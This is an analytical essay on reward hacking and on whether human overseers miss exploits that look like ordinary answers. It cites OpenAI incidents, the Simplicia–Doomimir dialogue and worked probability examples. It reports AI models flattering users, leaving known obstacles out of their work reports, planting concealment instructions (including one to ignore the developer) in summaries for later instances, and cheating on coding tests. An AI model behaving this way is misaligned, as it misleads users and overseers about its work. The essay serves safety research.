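As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids any mention of goblins, pigeons or other animals unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it, and OpenAI published a command to delete the instruction for users who wanted the creatures back. Figures for a model trained entirely after the other repairs would be the clearest test of OpenAI's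 explanation, but the company gave none.

OpenAI withdrew Nerdy about four months after the first count, even though a simple word search can find the exploit. No single word identifies padding or overconfidence, so a similar rise in either would be harder to measure, even after somebody suspected it. However, the metaphors misled nobody, so OpenAI had little reason to hurry.

### Obstacles missing from GPT-6.2's reports

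Users have more to lose when a model leaves out bad news. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which can carry out long professional and programming tasks and report on their work. According to OpenAI's safety summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

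Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that the omissions became more common in two tests. In one example, the file the model had to edit was missing. In *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, Owen (2026) cites a headline from the news site The New Stack that described Astra as twice as likely to hide coding failures, but points out that the headline doesn't name the model Astra was compared with.

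OpenAI's summary gives no cause for the omissions, but a reward could produce them. If a grader reads only the final report, a report that mentions a missing file may score lower than one that sounds complete, and training would then favour leaving such problems out.

But shorter writing could also explain some of the omissions. OpenAI advertises fewer output tokens and less filler in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, its developer guide describes Astra as "more concise and direct by default" than earlier models. This explanation is as speculative as the one about reward.

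Researchers could distinguish brevity from the effect of a reward for reports that sound successful by counting what the reports leave out. Suppose an older model's reports include 80% of obstacles and 80% of routine steps. If a newer model's reports include 60% of each, brevity may be enough to explain the change. If they still include 80% of the routine steps but only 60% of the obstacles, brevity alone won't explain the change, and such a reward becomes a more likely cause.

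In July 2026, an unreleased model from the Astra family inserted stray instructions into 27 summaries of its own work, including one to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this three weeks later and saw no obvious reward advantage to explain it, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*.

OpenAI's tests caught the omissions in GPT-6.2, whatever their cause. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the release, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI released the models anyway and added instructions to Codex, which it says reduced the omissions.

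Two months earlier, OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, partly because of a similar fault. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that internal tests had found several problems. The model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done.

These results are evidence that release checks sometimes catch plausible faults. A tester who knows that a file is missing can check whether the report mentions it, but a user who receives a tidy presentation may not know to ask about the file.

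### Cases that nobody reports

If OpenAI's explanations are right, the flattery and the goblins show that exploits which read like ordinary answers can pass a leading developer's release checks. One case is enough to show this, but even many cases would not show how often it happens, because exploits that nobody notices go unreported. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. One was sycophantic, but the share with exploits may be higher than one in five, since the other updates may contain some that were missed.

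The cases also don't allow a fair comparison with degenerate outputs. None of them involved gibberish, which could be because gibberish is easier to catch before release or because training seldom produces it.

Developers then choose which of the faults they notice to publish. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months of training and testing, in which models hid mistakes, invented data or shared files without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*, the company favours incidents that offer "useful evidence about how model misalignment arises", such as new ways of evading oversight. Another ordinary case of padding would probably not qualify. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI details six cases of AI models exhibiting 'misaligned' behavior* describes the six as initial findings, not a comprehensive account, and OpenAI warned readers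 not to use them to judge how often such incidents occur.

One of these disclosures includes a rate. Some models put instructions in summaries for their own later instances to conceal mistakes or misbehaviour. In one example, an agent that could not find some historical data proposed inventing plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected such instructions in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% of those from GPT-6 Astra. Unlike case reports, these figures show how often the behaviour was detected in a defined set of summaries, but they exclude any instructions that the monitoring did not recognize.

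The same cases also support a more optimistic reading. OpenAI began to fix the flattery within days, traced the source of the goblins within months, and found the omissions with its own tests. It promised sycophancy tests after the first case and built new tools for auditing models after the second, so it should be quicker to notice similar exploits in future. After a public release, hundreds of millions of people also use the model, and they see far more of its answers than any team of testers could.

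This argument is good for exploits that annoy people. It is weaker for exploits in general, because recent exploits that take years to notice haven't been found yet, so the known cases are bound to look quick to find.

Suppose a developer released a model with 100 exploits a year ago. Half take one month to discover on average, and the other half take five years. If each exploit's chance of discovery stays constant over time, people will have found nearly all of the first 50 by now, but only about 9 of the other 50. The 59 known exploits will have taken less than two months to find on average, while the average for all 100 will eventually be about two and a half years.

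People will have used a faulty model before even a quick fix arrives. OpenAI acknowledged that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had not primarily focused on when it released the flattering version.

Public scrutiny also depends on people disliking what they see. GPT-4o's flattery was heavy enough to irritate users within days. A smaller increase in flattery might have improved the model's ratings without provoking complaints, and OpenAI would have had little reason to look for it.

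## Whether ordinary-looking exploits are weak or strong evidence

If training made a chatbot slightly more flattering and nobody complained, the case would support the claim that overseers miss ordinary-looking exploits. It would be weaker evidence that training finds such exploits, because chatbots already flattered people.

### Three parts of the claim

The claim has three parts: optimization finds flaws, overseers miss them, and both problems get worse as optimization gets stronger.

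Gibberish is good evidence that optimization finds flaws. The reference model would almost never write the high-scoring string and no labeler asked for it, so it must have come from training. But gibberish is evidence against the claim about overseers, since anyone who reads it can see the fault. The evidence on stronger optimization is mixed. In OpenAI's summarization experiment, heavier training widened the gap between score and quality, but it also made the summaries more obviously broken.

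Flattery and padding are weak evidence that optimization exploits flaws, because the reference model already produces both. They are better evidence that overseers miss flaws, because labelers often like flattery and padding. Stronger optimization may make them easier to notice, as seems to have happened with GPT-4o, whose flattery became heavy enough to annoy the public.

| Part of the claim | Degenerate outputs | Human-plausible exploits |
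|---|---|---|
| Optimization finds a flaw | Strong support | Weak support if the habit was already common, more if the policy had to discover it |
| Overseers miss the flaw | Evidence against | Support, if a better judge confirms that the answers are bad |
| Both get worse with stronger optimization | More exploitation, but easier detection | Little direct evidence |

"Stronger optimization" can mean more training against the same reward, or a more capable model. Gao and colleagues found that larger policies began to overoptimize at almost the same KL divergence as smaller ones, which is evidence against an effect of size alone. But their policies were small by current standards, and their gold standard was a reward model rather than human judgment, so the finding doesn't show whether people miss more exploits when the model is more capable.

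### The case that they are weak evidence

Amplifying a habit takes very little search. Suppose one reference answer in ten flatters the user and the reward model always scores flattering answers higher. Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 drafts then gives a flattering answer 81% of the time. Getting the nonsense string from the earlier calculation as reliably would take more than 10²⁶ drafts. The larger claim is about powerful searches, so it doesn't cover a search through only 16 drafts.

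The fullest argument over this point took place on the discussion site LessWrong, in the comments on Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024). Its characters are Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone and borrows many of Yudkowsky's analogies. Davis kept arguing as Simplicia. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth replied as Doomimir and noted that he would not necessarily say all of it himself.

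Simplicia starts from a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of a robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the ball and the camera so that it only looked like it was grasping the ball. That policy had learned everything by reinforcement, whereas a language model gets most of its abilities from human text before RLHF begins. Simplicia expects RLHF to add some sycophancy and calls this a problem, but doubts that it is fatal.

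Simplicia is more impressed that GPT-4 did not use threats or bribes to get better ratings from its labelers, even though it was capable of thinking them up. Her explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model behave more like it did when it earned reward, which is different from making it plan how to get as much reward as possible.

Davis's dialogue also gives an example of a flaw that was easy to fix. An agent that had learned to collect a coin at the right-hand edge of a video game level kept running to the right after the coin had moved. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to correct this. In hindsight, the training setup explained the mistake, just as a reward based on users' approval would explain flattery. Doomimir asks whether anyone could have predicted that particular mistake, and he thinks such predictions will be necessary once mistakes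 are dangerous.

The harm from ordinary-looking exploits is also usually mild. Padding wastes time, and most flattery does little damage, although the false advice about rice could make someone ill. In EleutherAI's coding experiments, models often failed to discover deliberate flaws even when discovering them would have increased their reward.

The argument about habits works for flattery and padding but doesn't cover every plausible exploit. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) describes one that Sakana AI, a Japanese company, missed in its own system. Sakana had built an agent to speed up programs that run on graphics processors. It tested each new program by running the original first, then the new one, and comparing the results. One of the agent's programs passed without computing anything, by reusing memory in which the original had just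 left the correct answer. Independent researchers found the exploit after Sakana had released the agent and its programs.

In another case from the same post, the testing organization METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing its behavior. After several failures, o1-preview had the script copy the reference model and add random noise to the copy's weights to simulate fine-tuning. Neither exploit is a common habit of human writing. But both come from coding agents, so they don't show that training for chat produces exploits as inventive as these.

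The KL penalty is also a doubtful explanation for the absence of threats and bribes. A reply in the thread points out that the penalty becomes very large only for text that the base model would almost never write, and the web is full of threats and promises. Suppose the reference model offers its reader money in one answer out of 10,000. By the formula for the best policy, a reward advantage of 10.6β would raise that share to 80%. At β = 0.05, this is 0.53 points, which means labelers prefer the bribe about 63% of the time. The penalty would not stop a bribe that labelers liked that much, so threats and bribes are more likely absent because labelers don't like them.

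### Why undetected flaws may be better evidence

Wentworth gives the same explanation, that a labeler knows the model can't hurt or pay anyone. He recalls a Boy Scouts leadership exercise in which people tried to talk a partner into opening a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. As he remembers it, only two people succeeded: one handed over a real dollar, and Wentworth tricked his partner into believing that the exercise had ended. If raters respond to tricks more than to threats, training should favour tricks, so the absence of threats is not reassuring.

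Simplicia is hopeful mainly because researchers can study these systems experimentally and correct what goes wrong before anything more powerful arrives. She says, "The iterative design loop hasn't failed yet." Wentworth asks how she would know, since he thinks such a loop usually fails because nobody notices the problem. He considers a disaster that kills the people running the loop a much less typical failure.

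He offers several hypothetical examples:

- Raters believe a falsehood and reward the model for repeating it, even though the model has read papers by experts who know better.
- Nobody has time to check citations, so detailed ones earn high marks whether or not they are real.
- A recommendation works well at first and does terrible damage decades later, as leaded gasoline did.
- An option contributes slightly more to slave labor or factory farming than the alternatives, and even experts would struggle to work out by how much.

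The answers in these examples could all pass for good ones, so fresh labels would not correct them.

This is also Wentworth's objection to the summarization experiment, which Simplicia cites as proof that researchers can see overoptimization happen. They could see it only because human ratings fell, and ratings can't reveal the raters' own errors. The claim is about flaws that overseers miss, and overseers caught the garbled summaries. Fixing the flaws they catch makes a model look better but may not affect the ones they miss.

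*JDP Reviews IABIED* makes a similar point about reward models in its review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book arguing that superintelligent AI is dangerous. To judge a plan, a reward model needs enough information about the subject to distinguish a good plan from one that merely looks good. The review argues that a human perspective is almost by definition inadequate for judging a superintelligent planner, so a reward model trained only on human judgments would be inadequate too. The reward model would have to improve along with the planner, which requires a dependable way to extend human values to unfamiliar cases.

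The ease of the search, which seemed to make flattery weak evidence, can also be a reason to think it is strong evidence. If picking the best of 16 drafts is enough to exploit labelers' tastes, then labelers fail against a very weak optimizer, and there is little reason to trust them against a strong one. I find this the most persuasive argument for Wentworth's view, but it has a gap.

Any optimizer will exploit the easiest weaknesses first, and people may be better at resisting a more elaborate deception than a compliment.

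Overseers can also miss things because they haven't looked, as with ChatGPT's goblins. Wentworth only hints at the last step of the argument, that models with uncorrected flaws may be used to build later models or give them feedback. He concedes that how this would lead to extinction is among the least well explained parts of the case.

### Random errors and shared errors

Networks that learn to recognize handwritten digits still do well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. Given this, Simplicia asks in Davis's dialogue why biased human ratings should do more than reduce performance a little.

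Errors tend to cancel out when each label is more likely to be right than wrong. When each is more likely to be wrong, adding labels makes the majority vote less accurate. If each label is independently wrong 40% of the time, the majority of 101 labels is wrong only about 2% of the time, but if each is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time.

Wentworth answered by citing Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, which says that raters' errors are regular and predictable. Another commenter objected that digit recognition had also still worked when errors were concentrated on easily confused digits. Wentworth replied that the correct label was still the most common in those tests, and that accuracy fell from nearly 90% to about 50% once a wrong label became as common as the correct one. Another reply pointed out that accuracy had started to fall well before that, which Wentworth's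 explanation did not predict.

That dispute matters little for flattery. If labelers prefer a flattering answer 60% of the time, the experiments on digits offer no reassurance, because most of the labels are wrong. The experiments are more reassuring about mistakes that most labelers avoid.

Labels can also carry a correct but very weak signal. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) studies two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a subset of hard cases, where the feedback is systematically biased. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of prompts are hard and that labelers pick the better answer on them 51% of the time. To learn which of two answers is better, a developer then has to distinguish a 51% rate from a 49% rate. Each label on a hard prompt supplies about 0.0008 nats of evidence, so reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 5,800 such labels on average. If the developer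 can't tell which prompts are hard and samples at random, it takes about 580,000 labels. If labelers would choose the same way in both worlds, no number of labels can distinguish the two.

### Whether the claim can be tested

One objection to a claim about failures that nobody can see is that nothing could count against it if both visible failures and their absence confirm it. Davis compares the pessimist to someone who says that a gold-printing machine seems to work well but will surely kill everyone, and who refuses to predict anything that will happen before then.

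Wentworth accepts that it may look fishy to rest a case on failures that are hard to see, but says the difficulty "is not a coincidence, and is a central part of the threat model." That explains why evidence might be scarce, but it isn't evidence that the failures exist, since a chatbot with no faults would also show none.

His better answer is to check outputs against a gold standard. He cites OpenAI's experiments on weak-to-strong generalization, in which researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and compare the strong model's answers with the correct ones. The weak model stands in for the fallible human, and researchers can identify its mistakes because they have the correct answers.

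The thread shows that such results can be hard to interpret. Wentworth roughly estimated from the charts for language tasks that the weak model was right on about 60% of questions. The strong model repeated the weak model's wrong answer on about 70% of the rest, or 28% of all questions, and was wrong on only another 6% of all questions. He concluded that copying the weak model's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance.

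A commenter replied that the strong model might have got many of those questions wrong anyway. Two models can make the same mistakes because the questions are difficult, even if both learned from correct labels. The missing comparison is with a strong model trained on correct labels. If that model gave the same wrong answers on 40% of the questions the weak model missed, then 16 of Wentworth's 28 points would not be due to copying, leaving 12.

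The same commenter noted that the errors became rarer and less alike as the strong model grew relative to the weak one. This is evidence against the claim's point about stronger optimization, at least in these experiments. But the commenter also pointed to an appendix in which the strong model copied errors heavily when they were easy to predict, and a preference for flattery is easy to predict. Also, training a model to imitate labels doesn't reward it for finding the mistakes in them, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a policy for every mistake it finds.

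The claim can be tested where a better judge exists. If it is right, a weak judge will approve more answers that the better judge rejects as training gets stronger. If researchers repeatedly found that the number of such answers stayed flat or fell, the claim would lose support. One participant in the thread made predictions of this kind. They expected that careful early stopping could usually keep performance from falling as models grow, but that performance might still fall in games with built-in exploits.

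Researchers can also wait for better judges and recheck old answers with newer tools, much as CriticGPT found serious faults in training data that reviewers had called flawless. Neither method works for a system whose plans no available judge can assess. For such a system, the claim is an extrapolation, and how far to trust it depends on the trend in cases that people can check.

### An example with invented numbers

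Another commenter in the thread asked people on both sides to say how much each piece of evidence changes their view. The numbers below are invented, but they illustrate how much the answer depends on how an exploit was found.

On one view of training, the hidden-flaw view, most exploits look plausible, and people rarely discover the plausible ones. On another, the visible-flaw view, more exploits are degenerate, and people discover most exploits, whether plausible or degenerate.

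| | Hidden-flaw view | Visible-flaw view |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exploits that look plausible | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that people discover a plausible exploit | 10% | 80% |
| Chance that people discover a degenerate exploit | 90% | 90% |

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the two views by how many times more probable the evidence is under one than under the other. This calculation starts with even odds and leaves out the last two rows for now. A plausible exploit is twice as probable under the hidden-flaw view (80% against 40%), so seeing one raises that view's probability from 50% to 67%. Seeing a degenerate exploit instead lowers it from 50% to 25%.

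But people only see the exploits that someone discovered. On the hidden-flaw view, the share of discovered exploits that look plausible is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.1}{0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9}\approx0.31$$

and on the visible-flaw view it is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.9}\approx0.37$$

On the hidden-flaw view, plausible exploits are common but rarely discovered. A newly reported one is therefore now slightly more probable on the visible-flaw view, and it lowers the probability of the hidden-flaw view from 50% to about 45%. A reported case of gibberish would instead raise that probability to about 52%, so neither kind of report is strong evidence.

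An audit with an answer key is far more informative. Suppose researchers use the key to identify every exploit in a sample, then check which ones ordinary reviewers had noticed. At the rates in the table, reviewers would miss 74% of exploits on the hidden-flaw view and 14% on the visible-flaw view. Starting from 50%, the probability of the hidden-flaw view would therefore rise to 84% after one missed exploit, or fall to 23% after one caught exploit.

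The effect of case reports is also sensitive to the assumed discovery rate. If the visible-flaw view assumed that people discover only 40% of plausible exploits instead of 80%, a reported exploit would favour the hidden-flaw view by about 1.3 to 1. In the audit, a missed exploit would still favour the hidden-flaw view, by about 2.5 to 1.

Real cases can provide evidence that falls between a plain report and an audit. The flattering version of GPT-4o passed OpenAI's release checks, and hundreds of millions of users then gave it a larger and better test. Having both results is more informative than knowing only that the flattery was discovered, though published cases are still not a representative sample.

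### How the two kinds of evidence fit together

The most defensible position lies between the two cases. Gibberish shows that optimization can reach flaws far from anything the reference model would normally write, so it can do more than amplify the model's habits. Flattery and padding show that people can keep rewarding a fault, so human review does not reliably correct a reward. One can accept both findings and still doubt the larger claim, because the findings come from different exploits.

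To connect them, researchers would need an exploit that the reference model rarely produced, that reviewers accepted and that a better judge exposed. Sakana's program comes close because it used an unusual trick that passed the developer's check. The tangled programs in the study by Wen and colleagues are another candidate, though only ten people evaluated them and critics dispute the study's other half. Neither case shows what happens as optimization gets stronger. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the same test at several levels of training and with models of different ability, and count how many exploits reviewers miss each time.

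### Deliberate deception

Neither flattery nor gibberish is evidence that a model intends to deceive. A model can flatter because flattery earned reward, without representing what its overseers believe. Gibberish is even less like deliberate deception, since a model trying to hide an exploit would be unlikely to choose one that every reader notices.

Doomimir compares the danger to lending $5 to a con man, who pays it back so that you will trust him with more. His repayment is therefore no evidence that he is honest. Simplicia wants to distinguish this kind of strategic deception from cases in which training taught the wrong thing. Plausible exploits belong in the second category unless there is separate evidence of a strategy.

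*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* uses "deliberate" to mean that recent models often reason about how a test will grade them and knowingly take a shortcut, which need not involve deception. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1–2% of its task attempts. In one of them, o3 copied the reference solution's output instead of computing its own, and called this a "cheating route" in a code comment. It evidently knew that the method was a cheat but made no effort to hide it.

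A 2025 comment on that post argued that models probably weren't being deliberately dishonest, because they would likely admit to a hack if pressed, and that people could still spot most hacks with enough effort. Later tests by the UK's AI Security Institute weakened the first point, since models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating. But a false denial could itself be a habit that training rewarded. The experiments that changed models' beliefs about their grader address the question of dishonesty more directly, but they show only that behaviour depends on those beliefs, which doesn't establish that a model intends to mislead.

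Doomimir thinks intent matters less than it seems to. People who put out poisoned bait deceive the ants without thinking of it as deception, and an AI could mislead people in the same way while pursuing some other goal. A false answer misleads its reader whether or not the AI intended it to, but intent still matters to an overseer, because a model that flatters out of habit will do so during a test, while one that flatters as a strategy could stop whenever it suspects that someone is checking.
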